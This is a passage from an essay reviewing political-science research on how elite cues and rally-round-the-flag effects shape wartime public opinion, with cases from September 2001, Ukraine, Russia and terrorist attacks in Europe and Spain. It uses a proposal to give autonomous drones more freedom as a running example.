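On this account, the best time to announce a controversial weapon is early in a war. Even then, the public may not believe the president, and Americans did not rally behind the Iran war of 2026. But secrecy might let leaders shape public perceptions of a weapon for longer than perceptions of a whole war. Journalists can count coffins and map the front line, but few people outside the armed forces could check whether a drone had picked its targets well, unless an obvious mistake, such as a strike on a bus, was filmed.

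Vague rules also help leaders shape public opinion. Reiter and Greenhill (2024), in *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance*, used two survey experiments to study what Americans think a treaty obliges their country to do. They argue that flexible treaty language lets leaders influence whether the public thinks an ally's situation calls for military intervention. The phrase "human supervision" of a weapon is at least as flexible as such treaty language.

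In *Performing on Cue*, Gelpi (2010) put both events and leaders' opinions into a newspaper story about the Iraq war and compared their effects. According to a later critique, he found that "surprising events", meaning events that ran against a person's existing attitude, changed minds significantly more than "surprising opinions" did. A supporter of the war, for example, would react more to news of a setback than to an unexpected speech. Gelpi took this as support for the view that people weigh costs and benefits, a view that Berinsky rejects in his wartime studies.

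The critique, *Surprising Events and Surprising Opinions*, disputes that reading and argues that attitude strength and source credibility matter. Both are plausible reasons for caution. A single news item can be enough to change a weak opinion, but perhaps no item would change a firm one. An opinion can also surprise readers without being credible to them, if they think the speaker has poor judgment. A fair test would need a speaker whom readers trust as much as they trust the newspaper's account of the fighting.

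Even if Gelpi is right, leaders keep some influence over how people respond to events. His participants read the news in a clear report, but in a real war somebody has to decide whether a failed attack was a setback or, despite the losses, a step towards victory. Politicians will offer both descriptions within hours.

### Critics from the president's own party

Howell and Kriner's experiments on Iraq suggested that politicians persuade best when they share the listener's party or speak against their own interests. Ordinary reasoning about motives explains the second finding. Baum and Groeling's *War Stories* treats politicians, journalists and the public as three groups with their own interests and biases. A voter who sees politics this way will discount a senator's praise for a president from the senator's party, because the senator would probably have praised him anyway.

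Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. A voter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new weapon is a sound idea. He believes that senators from the president's party back 95 percent of the president's sound proposals and 70 percent of his unsound ones. Opposition senators, he thinks, back only 30 percent of the sound ones and 5 percent of the unsound. If a senator from the president's party endorses the weapon, Bayes' rule for updating a probability gives

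P(sound | endorsed) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

so her support raises his confidence by only eight points. If she opposes the weapon, it drops to 14 percent. For an opposition senator the pattern reverses. Her support lifts his confidence to 86 percent, and her opposition merely lowers it to 42.

The calculation depends on the voter having a firm idea of what each party usually does. Kertzer, Brooks and Brooks (2021) tested this with two national survey experiments in *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?* They found that Americans' images of the parties vary between foreign policy issues but are generally weaker and less distinct than in domestic politics. If voters do not know which party to expect to support autonomous drones, they have little reason to be surprised by any senator's view of them, and an endorsement from the other side loses some of its value.

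Critics in the president's party also leave its voters unable to settle the matter by following the party. Jost and Kertzer (2024), in *Armies and Influence*, asked whom people believe in that situation. They used conjoint experiments, which randomly vary several features of a person or policy at once to estimate how much weight respondents give to each. When cabinet advisers offered conflicting information, Americans deferred heavily to those with military credentials, even on non-military subjects.

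### Generals and the Security Council

Generals have an advantage over politicians as a source of cues. In 2019, 73 percent of Americans reported confidence in the armed forces, 38 percent in the Supreme Court and 11 percent in Congress, according to a post on The Journal of Politics blog. Civilian leaders know this and often publicize their officers' advice when they want support for a decision.

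The largest test, with nearly 12,000 completed interviews, is Golby, Feaver and Dropp's *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018). Some participants learned what senior military leaders thought of a proposed intervention abroad before giving their own opinion. Hearing that the officers opposed it increased public opposition, and hearing that they supported it increased support by a smaller amount. Golby, Feaver and Dropp say that officers can "nudge" public opinion, but only under certain conditions.

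The senator example would predict this difference between the two effects if people assume that generals usually go along with military action. People may also simply take warnings more seriously than reassurance. Either way, a president who wants to give drones more freedom would gain some support by announcing it alongside a general, and would probably lose more if other generals objected in public.

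International organizations can also endorse a war. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) compared a representative sample of 1,000 Americans with a sample of foreign policy professionals from government, journalism, universities, think tanks and interest groups. Both groups considered seven possible reasons for using American troops, such as a North Korean invasion of South Korea or a threat to the oil supply. Half of each group read that the United States would act unilaterally, and the other half read that the UN Security Council had authorized the mission.

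Security Council authorization raised support by an average of six percentage points among the public and 15 among the professionals. It made a difference to the public in only three of the seven scenarios, and to the professionals in six. This fits poorly with the popular explanation that people use the Security Council as a "second opinion" on whether their president's plan is wise, since professionals know more and should need a second opinion less. They may instead care more about whether other countries regard a war as legitimate, or expect allies to share its costs.

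The six-point effect may be larger than a UN vote would have in practice. Moments after reading the scenarios, about a quarter of the public sample in one condition and a third in the other could not correctly say whether the missions were unilateral or authorized, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Experiments also tend to give respondents little else to think about, and Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) found that effects shrink when researchers add more context.

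UN support looked far more important in Gallup's poll from before the Iraq war than it proved to be. The Security Council never authorized the war, and France and Russia threatened to veto any resolution that did. Still, about three-quarters of Americans supported the war, according to Gershkoff and Kushner. They doubt that patriotism alone explains such high support, and attribute most of it to how the Bush administration presented the war.

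In a paired experiment, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*) found that foreign policy professionals underestimate how much the public responds to international organizations. So officials may ignore a UN objection that would lower their public support at home by a few points. If they have read the Iraq polls, they may also think they can regain that support.

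### People who have already made up their minds

Members of the same party disagree about foreign policy, and some are harder for leaders to sway than others. *Elite Cues and Public Attitudes Towards Military Alliances* (Alley 2023) divided Republicans and Democrats into four wings each, according to how isolationist they were and how readily they favoured military force. It then used two conjoint experiments to test which wings changed their views on forming or keeping an alliance when their party's leaders took a position. Alley decided in advance to call leaders' influence "extensive" if they moved at least three of their party's four wings, "conditional" if they moved two, and minimal if they moved one or none.

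By that standard, leaders' influence was extensive. The exceptions were Democrats who firmly supported alliances and Republicans who were consistently sceptical of them. Both groups discounted their leaders' cues, which is unsurprising because they had the firmest reasons for their views. If opposition to autonomous weapons is similar, people who object on principle will be the hardest for a president to win over, even within his party. People who only worry about errors should be easier to persuade.

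The kind of cue also matters. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) reports four survey experiments on whether Americans would defend South Korea. When the text didn't mention parties, respondents supported South Korea even at the risk of military casualties or economic costs, though Republicans supported it less than Democrats did. Stronger cues, which appealed to respondents' party identity, could change attitudes considerably. So the support found with a neutral survey question may weaken if one party's politicians start treating the commitment as the other party's cause.

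There is also evidence that people follow their party's cues outside foreign policy. Barber and Pope's *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking* (2023) cites research by Hill and Huber, who told people how each party's legislators had voted on a bill. Many changed their position to match their party's. Barber and Pope also cite several reasons to expect exceptions. For example, Mullinix varied how important and how polarized an issue was, and found that the public did not follow its parties blindly.

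A person's existing views can also limit persuasion. In their theoretical model of how audiences respond to accusations, Chaudoin and Lim expect the most persuasion among people who trust the source and do not already agree with it. The president's most loyal supporters trust the source, but very often they already agree with it.

### Arguments against one's own leader

Someone who follows her party's leader might treat his position as one good reason among others, or she might let it stop her listening to the other side. Zaller's model is closer to the second, at least for people who follow politics closely.

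Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) measured how far persuasive messages moved people, and whether the messages moved them less when they knew that their own party's leader took the opposite position. Their experiment, described in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, covered 24 policy issues and used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. The leaders were Donald Trump for Republicans and Joe Biden for Democrats.

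In a study by Tappin and colleagues, a leader's position influenced people's attitudes, as MIT Sloan (2023) stresses in its account, but it did not, to any meaningful extent, make them ignore the arguments against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Republican rates her support for a policy at 50 out of 100. Learning that Trump opposes it lowers her rating by eight points, and a good argument for it raises her rating by five. If loyalty made her ignore the argument, she would end up at about 42 after hearing both. In the study, people behaved as though the two effects simply add up, which would put her at 47. Rand, in *Have We Become Too Partisan to Be Swayed*, describes the cue and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence that people combine.

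The result held across a wide range of issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced it in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and it held up under several additional checks. The result is somewhat more convincing because Adam Berinsky, who co-wrote the original study, gave leaders a large role in his studies of wartime opinion.

But in the experiment, the researchers showed an argument to everyone who was supposed to read one. In Zaller's terms, they made reception almost certain and tested only acceptance. Outside the experiment, a Republican who is open to arguments against Trump's position might never hear anyone make a good one, or might hear it only along with a commentator's explanation of why it is wrong.

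### How far publics follow

Kertzer and Zeitzoff's participants relied more on their own attitudes toward using force than on any cue, and Tappin and colleagues' participants took in arguments that their leader rejected. The claim that publics "largely follow" their leaders in wartime is therefore too strong if it means that people have no views until a leader supplies them, or that they ignore other arguments once a leader has done so.

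The claim is more accurate as a description of how opinion divides. When party leaders split over a policy, their supporters tend to split too, and Alley's results suggest that most wings of a party will go along. The claim is also more accurate early in a war, when officials hold most of the information, and on technical questions that people have not thought about. The rules for an autonomous weapon could meet both conditions.

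Much of a leader's power may therefore depend on what the public hears. If the opposition kept quiet about the drones and the generals endorsed them, the president's supporters would hear little that contradicted him. But if two retired generals and a senator from his own party spent a month explaining on television how the drones could mistake a farmer for a soldier, some of those supporters would probably change their minds, even if the president's position stayed the same.

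## How a rally behind the government forms

In 1970 John Mueller published a study of American presidents' approval ratings from Harry Truman to Lyndon Johnson. The ratings tended to fall the longer a president stayed in office, but occasionally an international event interrupted the decline with a short rise, which Mueller called the "rally round the flag" effect. According to Mueller, as quoted in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* (Murray, 2017), the event must be international, involve the United States "and particularly the president directly", and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused".

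Mueller had a reason for each condition. A domestic crisis such as a riot or a scandal is at least as likely to divide people as to unite them. A war between two foreign powers may split the public's sympathies or seem irrelevant to people at home. Even an important event may never have everyone's attention at once if it unfolds gradually.

An event can meet the conditions whether or not the president handles it well, and it need not be violent. Mueller's list of rally events included summit meetings with the leaders of other major powers, dramatic technological developments and the start of each presidential term, though the last is hard to reconcile with his first condition. Many later researchers count only major uses of force during a crisis, so two studies of "rallies" may have few events in common. New rules allowing drones to attack without approval would probably not qualify under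 any of these definitions, although the enemy attack that prompted them might.

### Patriotism or opinion leadership

Approval of the government can rise after an attack, even though the government has just failed to protect its citizens. Georgarakis (2021), in *Anatomy of the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, calls this a paradox and cites research showing that terrorist attacks with higher death tolls produce larger rallies.

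The early explanation was patriotism. People who feel their country is in danger identify more strongly with it, and the president benefits because he is its most visible symbol. Some scholars thought the response was automatic. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1967 that a crisis would raise a president's popularity at first, whether or not he acted firmly or seemed able to cope.

Richard Brody, a political scientist at Stanford, disagreed. In his account, which researchers call the opinion leadership explanation, a rally begins with what other politicians do. When a crisis breaks suddenly, the president has nearly all the information about it. Out-party leaders know too little to criticize him safely, so they keep quiet or offer vague support. Because of indexing, reporters then carry little except the administration's version. Citizens who normally hear the president praised and attacked in the same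 bulletin now hear mostly praise, and they conclude that he is doing his job well. His approval falls back when the critics return. If they never stop criticizing, no rally occurs, and his rating may even drop. The theory therefore requires cues that cross party lines, which are hard to come by in a polarized country, as Hurley (2026) notes in *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*

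Brody pointed to two similar incidents with opposite results. In 1968 North Korea captured the American ship *Pueblo* and its crew, and President Johnson's approval fell. In 1975 Cambodia seized another American ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Gerald Ford's approval rose. If patriotism automatically raised a president's approval in a crisis, both men should have gained. But Johnson was already fighting an unpopular war in Vietnam, and North Korea held the crew for eleven months, while Ford sent in the marines and had his crew back within days. Americans may have preferred the president who got results. Even so, the fall in Johnson's approval is enough to refute Waltz's claim that firmness makes no difference.

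*Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (Baker and Oneal, 2001) examined how presidential popularity changed after the 193 militarized disputes that one large database recorded for the United States between 1933 and 1992. Rallies were more likely when the White House drew attention to a dispute, and larger when both parties supported the president's policy. Baker and Oneal concluded that the patriotism explanation was not well founded. But politicians often take positions they expect to be popular, so some of the cues may have followed public opinion instead of leading it.

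One of their results also fits the patriotism explanation rather well. In roughly four of the 193 cases (about 2 percent), the president led the country into a full-scale war, and these wars consistently produced large rallies. Brody's mechanism doesn't obviously explain why wars should be so different from the other cases, but a patriotic response would explain it if that response depends on how serious the threat is.

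Murray also describes Suzanne Parker's research on the 1991 Gulf War. When the war began, Americans approved more of President George H. W. Bush, thought better of Congress, trusted the government more and took a more favourable view of the economy. A pause in criticism of the president gives people no particular reason to think better of Congress. Views of the economy may have improved because war coverage pushed bad economic news off the front page, but taken together the changes look like a warmer feeling about the country as a whole.

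### Who has room to rally

Whatever causes a rally, most of it has to come from people outside the leader's party. This follows from arithmetic. The change in overall approval is the sum, across groups, of each group's share of the electorate multiplied by the change within it:

change in overall approval = Σ (group's share × change in group's approval)

In a hypothetical electorate, 30 percent of adults belong to the president's party, 40 percent are independents and 30 percent belong to the out-party. Before a crisis, 90 percent of the president's party, 35 percent of independents and 8 percent of the out-party approve of the president, or about 43 percent of all adults.

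| Group | Share of electorate (%) | Approval before (%) | Points contributed to overall rating | Most the group could still add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's party | 30 | 90 | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| Independents | 40 | 35 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Out-party | 30 | 8 | 2.4 | 27.6 |
| Everyone | 100 | | 43.4 | 56.6 |

If every member of the president's party came to approve of her, her overall rating would rise by only 3 points. A rise in out-party approval from 8 to 48 percent would add 12 points, so a president can have a sizable rally while most of the out-party still disapproves.

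Matthew Baum argues in *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* (2002) that the people who rally are mostly those near the threshold between approval and disapproval. A person who detests the president has plenty of room to move toward approval, but also has a counterargument ready for anything said in his favour. The people likely to switch are those who mildly disapprove, most of whom are independents or members of the party opposing the president.

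Baum tested this on 834 Gallup polls from 1953 to 1998, including 66 taken just after a major American use of force. Under Republican presidents, approval after these uses of force rose by 7.9 percent among Democrats, 4.1 percent among independents and 2.5 percent among Republicans. These increases are proportional, so they overstate the differences between the groups in percentage points. An average of 38 percent of Democrats approved of Republican presidents when Democrats controlled part of Congress, so a 7.9 percent increase is about 3 points. Republicans started at about 81 percent, so a 2.5 percent increase is about 2 points. Given the group sizes in the table, Democrats and independents would still supply about three-quarters of the rally.

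The average effects under Democratic presidents were too small to distinguish from chance, but Republicans did rally more to Democratic presidents after months of high inflation. Baum expected this because a bad economy leads mild supporters to disapprove of the president, and a crisis can then win them back.

### September 2001

A Gallup poll completed on September 10, 2001, the day before al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, put President George W. Bush's approval at 51 percent. Gallup's next poll, on September 14 and 15, put it at 86 percent, and a week later it reached 90. Gallup had never recorded a larger rally than this 39-point rise. ABC News and the *Washington Post* also found 86 percent approval in the days after the attacks, and CBS News and the *New York Times* found 84, so the rise was not peculiar to Gallup's methods.

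Republicans could not have produced much of this rise. If Bush had started with the usual 81 percent approval in his own party, and Republicans had made up 30 percent of adults, unanimous Republican approval would have added less than 6 points. Approval among Democrats must have risen sharply. Even if everyone who still withheld approval at the peak had been a Democrat, and Democrats had made up only 30 percent of adults, two-thirds of Democrats would have approved of Bush, whose disputed election many of them had bitterly resented ten months earlier.

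Nearly everyone had heard about the September 11 attacks, including people who normally ignore politics, and this affected who rallied. The Monkey Cage (2008), a political science blog, describes Jonathan Ladd's analysis of a survey of the same people in 2000 and 2002. Among the less politically aware, ratings of Bush rose significantly whatever people thought about defence policy. The more aware rallied less, and how much they did depended on whether they shared Bush's views on defence. Ladd's interpretation is that the attacks led the more aware to give defence more weight when they judged the president, so a hawkish Democrat would have thought better of Bush without changing her mind about anything else.

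The two interviews were two years apart, so other events could have contributed. But the result fits Zaller's model, since almost everyone received the news and less aware people had less reason to resist it.

Hetherington and Nelson (2003), in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect*, used Bush's ratings to compare the two explanations, patriotism and opinion leadership. They found patriotism more persuasive in explaining how the rally began. Americans expressed more allegiance to the nation and its institutions as well as to the president, as they had in the Gulf War. They thought opinion leadership better explained how long the rally lasted.

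They also questioned the order of events in Brody's theory. Opposition leaders and journalists may have held back from criticizing Bush because they saw how patriotic the public had become and feared a backlash. On September 14 only one member of Congress voted against authorizing military force. Most of the rise in approval had probably happened by then, so it is hard to treat this near-unanimity as the cause of the rally, as a believer in opinion leadership might. The polls can't show whether the public or the politicians united first, because politicians had been declaring their unity since the evening of the attacks.

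Later work by Cindy Kam and Jennifer Ramos, which Murray summarizes, suggests how patriotism could give way to party cues as a rally fades. In this account, people rallied after the attacks because they thought of themselves first as Americans. As the threat receded, they began to think of themselves again as Democrats or Republicans and paid more attention to their party's leaders. By then Democratic leaders were criticizing the president again.

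The attack on Pearl Harbor also killed thousands of Americans and united the country's politicians, but it raised Franklin Roosevelt's approval by only 12 points. Patriotism alone doesn't explain why the rise was so small. Baum's argument about thresholds helps explain it, because Roosevelt was already much more popular than Bush had been, which left fewer people to win over. Americans had also been following the war in Europe and Asia for years, so a crisis was less of a shock in 1941 than in 2001.

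### Anger, anxiety and national honour

In *Threat, Politics, and Attitudes* (2011), Lambert, Schott and Scherer argue that anger matters more to a rally than anxiety and the desire for security, which they say earlier models emphasized. Which emotion people feel depends on how they appraise the situation. They tend to feel anxious when they do not know what will happen next, and angry when they believe an identifiable person has done wrong. Angry people tend to want the wrongdoer punished, and a president, as commander-in-chief, is in a position to do that.

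WashU's *Anger drives support for wartime presidents* (2010) reports an earlier study in which the same three psychologists and several other colleagues reached this conclusion. They found that anger both set off the rally effect and sustained it.

A national telephone survey after September 11 is consistent with this. In *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) distinguished perceived threat, the judgment that another attack is likely, from anxiety, the distress a person feels about it. A person can expect another attack without feeling anxious. They conclude that perceived threat increases the desire for retaliation, but that anxiety makes people more averse to risk. The minority of Americans who were highly anxious after the attacks approved less of Bush, were less willing to support aggressive military action, and were more inclined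 to want the United States to stay out of other countries' affairs.

The most frightened Americans were not Bush's warmest supporters, which suggests that fear was not the main cause of the rally. An event with no obvious culprit, such as a power failure that might be sabotage, could therefore alarm a country without much increasing support for its leader. However, anxious people may have differed from calm ones before the attacks, and a survey taken afterwards cannot fully rule this out.

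Anger also has a target, which may limit what it changes. A person who wants revenge on a terrorist group, for example, has no particular reason to change her views on taxes. External attacks do make people more militaristic and more favourable to conservative views, and WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) attributes the shift more to anger than to fear. But Eadeh and Lambert's *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven “Shifts to the Right”* describes the changes that Islamist threats produce as narrow.

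Relatively few wars and security crises have led to rallies in the United States. In *Rally ‘round the Flag* (2022), the sociologist Yuval Feinstein links those that did to a search for national honour and respect. An attack injures a country's standing as well as its people, and citizens may approve of a leader who seems to be restoring that standing. This explanation is compatible with the research on anger, since people who feel humiliated are often angry. But it widens the range of events that could start a rally, because a foreign government can insult a country without attacking it.

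### Ukraine after February 2022

Volodymyr Zelensky was an unpopular president when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), 80 percent of Ukrainians trusted him after the 2019 elections. By February 2022, only 37 percent did, and more people distrusted him than trusted him (LB.ua, 2024). After the invasion, trust jumped to 90 percent.

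Zelensky's rating rose 53 points and Bush's rose 39, but Zelensky started lower. Bush gained 39 of the 49 points he could have gained, or 80 percent, and Zelensky gained 53 of 63, or 84 percent. By this measure the two rallies were almost the same size, although one poll asked about trust and the other about approval of the president's performance.

The population that wartime polls cover also changes, a problem Gallup did not face in 2001. KIIS's survey of May 2025, for instance, left out people in occupied territory and those who had gone abroad since the invasion, according to Babel's *KIIS* (2025). If Zelensky's critics were more likely to end up in either group, trust in him would have risen in the polls without anyone changing their mind. However, the effect cannot have been very large. If a fifth of adults had dropped out of the pollsters' reach and none of them had trusted him, the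 37 percent would have become about 46 percent of those who remained, and the rally would still have been 44 points. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticize their president to a stranger on the telephone while Russian troops were advancing, an effect no one can quantify.

The rally extended to other parts of the state, as Parker had found in the United States. The Kyiv Independent's *Poll* describes another KIIS survey taken after the invasion, in which 73 percent of respondents trusted Zelensky, 54 percent the government and about half their regional and local authorities. Trust in these bodies had risen significantly, and Ukrainians also trusted law enforcement more than in 2021. The patriotism explanation predicts this pattern. The pattern also fits a comparison of many countries by Douglas Gibler and colleagues, who found that conflicts over territory are especially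 likely to make people identify with their nation. The invasion was such a conflict, and it threatened the capital. But the polls don't show how far Ukrainians were also responding to politicians who had stopped attacking Zelensky, so they cannot rule out that opinion leadership contributed.

Trust in the president then fell to 77 percent in December 2023 and 59 percent in May 2024. In February 2025 it was 57 percent, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Level of people's trust in Zelenskyy decreases* (2025). That month Ukraine's relations with the new US administration worsened, and on February 28 Zelensky left the White House early after a public confrontation in the Oval Office. KIIS soon reported that trust in him had risen to 68 percent. Its executive director, Anton Hrushetsky, called this a "rally around the flag", according to Ukrinform's *KIIS*.

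The quarrel met all three of Mueller's conditions, even though it was with Ukraine's most important supplier of weapons and involved no attack. Feinstein's emphasis on honour seems to fit this case better than a theory based on physical danger, since Ukrainians may well have felt that the Americans had insulted their country along with its president. But they also had a practical reason to unite behind their government, because losing American aid would have put them in greater danger from Russia.

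Trust in Zelensky reached 74 percent in early May, just after the two governments signed an agreement on Ukraine's mineral resources, but had fallen again by June. KIIS had no data on why it fell, but suggested that the spring's sense of unity was weakening and that people saw no progress towards ending the war. In March 2026, far more Ukrainians still trusted him than on the eve of the invasion, according to *Trust in Zelenskyy has risen to 62% compared to February*.

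## How large, how common and how lasting rallies are

Writing about rallies tends to return to the same few cases. Elinder, Erixson and Hammar (2026), in *The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments*, name the Falklands War, the Gulf War and the attacks of September 2001 as the famous ones, and add that researchers still don't understand well when and why conflicts cause rallies. People remember these cases because the rallies were so large. If a border incident leaves a prime minister's approval unchanged, writers have little reason to discuss it.

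### What a fuller list looks like

Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found only three American conflicts since the start of the Second World War with clear double-digit gains in net presidential approval: the Gulf War (29 points), the Second World War (19) and Iraq (17). Net approval is the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, so a person who switches from disapproving to approving counts twice. If everyone who changed their view made that switch, the Iraq war raised approval itself by only eight or nine points. The larger rally of September 2001 is missing, presumably because Morris counted only conflicts.

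Conflicts have had similarly uneven effects on Vladimir Putin's approval in Russia. According to research cited by Elinder and colleagues, his approval rose after the war with Georgia in 2008 and the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but a dispute with Japan over the Kuril Islands in 2006 and the air strikes in Syria in 2015 had little or no effect.

Academic journals can make the problem worse by publishing only statistically significant rises. Suppose that 100 researchers each study one attack, and that every attack raises approval by exactly one point. Their surveys are small, so each estimate has a standard error of three points, and only estimates of about six points or more count as significant rises. Roughly five of the 100 studies will be published, and their average estimate will be about seven points. Even if all five are competent and honest, a reader of the journals would think the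 effect seven times as large as it is. Researchers call this the file-drawer problem because the unpublished studies stay in file drawers.

### Disputes between states

One remedy is to choose the events by a rule and report the results for all of them. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, did this for 46 militarized disputes between states, using 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries. On average, the disputes lowered approval of national leaders. The drop was smaller in some of the circumstances that theories of the rally treat as important. Seo and Horiuchi conclude that leaders cannot rely on such disputes to become more popular.

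There were about 740 responses per dispute. If half came before the dispute and half after, a single dispute would have to move approval by about seven points for the change to stand out from chance. Pooling all 46 disputes makes it possible to detect a much smaller average effect.

But an average over 46 disputes may be a poor guide to a major war. Militarized disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. In Baker and Oneal's American data, it was the few full-scale wars that consistently produced large rallies.

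The invasion of Ukraine fits that pattern. Elinder and colleagues compared Russians polled by the Levada Center and Gallup before the invasion with those polled after it began. The invasion raised support for Putin and made Russians more optimistic about the future, more hostile to the West and less inclined to emigrate. Residents of Moscow were an exception.

Polls in a police state are hard to trust because respondents may say what they think is safe. However, support fell in the same surveys when Putin announced a partial mobilization in September 2022, although criticism had become more dangerous by then. Some Russians were evidently still willing to tell an interviewer that they were unhappy. Emigration cannot explain much of the earlier rise either. Even if a million people left that year and all opposed Putin, they made up less than 1 percent of the population.

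### Terrorist attacks

Far more researchers have studied reactions to terrorism. Godefroidt's (2022) *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* is a meta-analysis of 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. A meta-analysis puts the results of many studies on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Godefroidt used the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Her 360 estimates for rallies averaged *r* = 0.090.

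A correlation is hard to picture, but a standard formula turns it into a difference between two equally large groups, in this case people who have been exposed to terrorism and people who have not:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.180 / 0.996 ≈ 0.18

The result, *d*, is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. If overall approval were 50 percent, an *r* of 0.090 would mean that 45.5 percent of the unexposed group and 54.5 percent of the exposed group approved of the leader. Most politicians would welcome a nine-point gain, though Bush gained more than four times as much in September 2001.

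Terrorism was somewhat more strongly correlated with hostility to outgroups such as Muslims and immigrants (*r* = 0.126) and with political conservatism (0.131) than with support for the government. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. Still, people who hear of an attack seem at least as likely to think worse of outgroups as to think better of the government.

The average for rallies also conceals very large differences:

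| Studies of rallies | r | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| About the September 2001 attacks | 0.224 | 0.46 |
| About other terrorism | 0.061 | 0.12 |
| In the United States | 0.155 | 0.31 |
| In Israel | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| In other countries | 0.053 | 0.11 |

The effect in Israel is indistinguishable from zero. Estimates were particularly high when researchers asked about Bush, and Godefroidt suspects that much of what the literature calls a rally effect is the American reaction to Bush after the attacks of September 2001. Similarly, Randahl found that terrorism had no short-term effect on support for American presidents when he excluded that month (cited in Falcó-Gimeno, Muñoz and Pannico 2022, *Double-Edged Bullets*).

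Even 0.090 may be too high. Godefroidt found publication bias in the research on rallies, though little sign of it in the research on hostility and conservatism. Many of the studies she collected also ask respondents how worried or angry they are about terrorism and relate the answers to their political views, rather than comparing people before and after an attack. A woman who trusts the president may worry about terrorism because he keeps warning her about it, in which case her trust caused the worry. This problem matters less for rallies than for hostility and conservatism, because Godefroidt's estimates for rallies varied less with the method. Only seven of the 326 studies come from non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Colombia, some of which have suffered far more terrorism than Europe has.

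### Two searches with different answers

Two teams have since searched systematically for attacks that happened during surveys, and they came to opposite conclusions.

In *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*, Nägel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) looked for every jihadist attack that killed at least one civilian while European Social Survey interviews were under way in the same country. They found eight: two each in France, Israel and Russia, and one each in Germany and the Netherlands. Respondents rated their trust in the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians from 0 to 10. Nägel and colleagues published their plan in advance, analysed each attack separately and then combined the results.

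None of the combined effects was statistically significant. The closest to significance was a 0.14-point rise in trust in parliament. Trust in the police and the legal system was flat or slightly lower. Only the January 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo* had a clear positive effect on most measures, and it is also one of the most studied attacks. Trust fell after the January 2011 bombing of a Moscow airport, which people linked to failures in the security services, but few researchers using this method had paid attention to that case. *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*, a shorter account by the same team, adds that even the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market and a 2003 suicide bombing in Tel Aviv that killed 22 civilians barely had a measurable effect.

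The other team studied only Spain, where the Basque separatist group ETA killed more than 800 people over four decades. Falcó-Gimeno, Muñoz and Pannico (2025), in *Voters rally around the incumbent in the aftermath of terrorist attacks*, used a computer program to match about 2,000 attacks with about 2,000 official opinion surveys. They kept only attacks that made the front page of the newspaper *El País*, and dropped people in the "before" group who had lived through another prominent attack in the previous week. This left 93 attacks between 1988 and 2005, each paired with one or more surveys, for a total of 142 pairings.

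In the Spanish region where an attack took place, the share of people who intended to vote for the governing party rose by about four percentage points from about 13 percent, an increase of nearly a third. Support for the opposition fell by about three points. Neither changed elsewhere in the country.

### Why the answers differ

The simplest explanation is that Nägel and colleagues compared whole countries before and after an attack, whereas the Spanish rally was confined to one region. If that region held a tenth of the population, a four-point rise there would add 0.4 points to the national figure, far too little for a survey of a couple of thousand people to detect. They would probably have reported no effect if they had applied their method to a typical ETA attack.

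The two teams also asked about different things. "Politicians" include the opposition, so trust in politicians as a group may not change if a government gains votes at the opposition's expense. Trust in the police is even further from approval of a leader. *United or Divided?*, a study of Israeli opinion in wartime, looks for a rise in support for the government and the prime minister. It does not count high trust in the military as a rally, because Israelis trust the military in calmer times too.

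But the choice of question cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers have asked about leaders directly and found no rally. Horiuchi and Johnson (2026), in *Reassessing Gendered Reactions to Terrorist Attacks*, studied the May 2017 bombing of a concert in Manchester. Earlier work had concluded that the bombing reduced support for the prime minister, Theresa May, perhaps because voters judge women leaders more harshly on security. Horiuchi and Johnson noticed that her ratings fell steadily throughout the survey period.

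A trend like that can look like the effect of an attack. If a leader's approval falls by one point every three days, her average approval in the 15 days after any date will be about five points lower than in the 15 days before it, even if nothing happened that day. When Horiuchi and Johnson allowed for the trend, the apparent damage from the bombing was no longer statistically significant. A second survey, by Gallup, showed no drop. Horiuchi and Johnson then used Gallup's data to examine major attacks in African countries, all under male leaders, and found no rally.

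Differences between the attacks probably matter less than one might expect. Some of the European attacks got little publicity, and the media almost ignored one in Chechnya in 2008, while the Spanish study counted only attacks that made the front page. Yet everyone in Germany heard about the Christmas market attack. Many Europeans also see jihadists as foreign enemies, so jihadist attacks should provoke a stronger rally than attacks by a domestic group like ETA, but they provoked a weaker one.

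Who was in government mattered more. In Spain the rally occurred mostly under the conservative People's Party and was close to zero under the Socialists, although terrorism did not push voters towards right-wing parties in general. Attacks on civilians helped the government most, and attacks on soldiers and police officers made no difference. Falcó-Gimeno and colleagues think people turn to the government when they feel threatened themselves.

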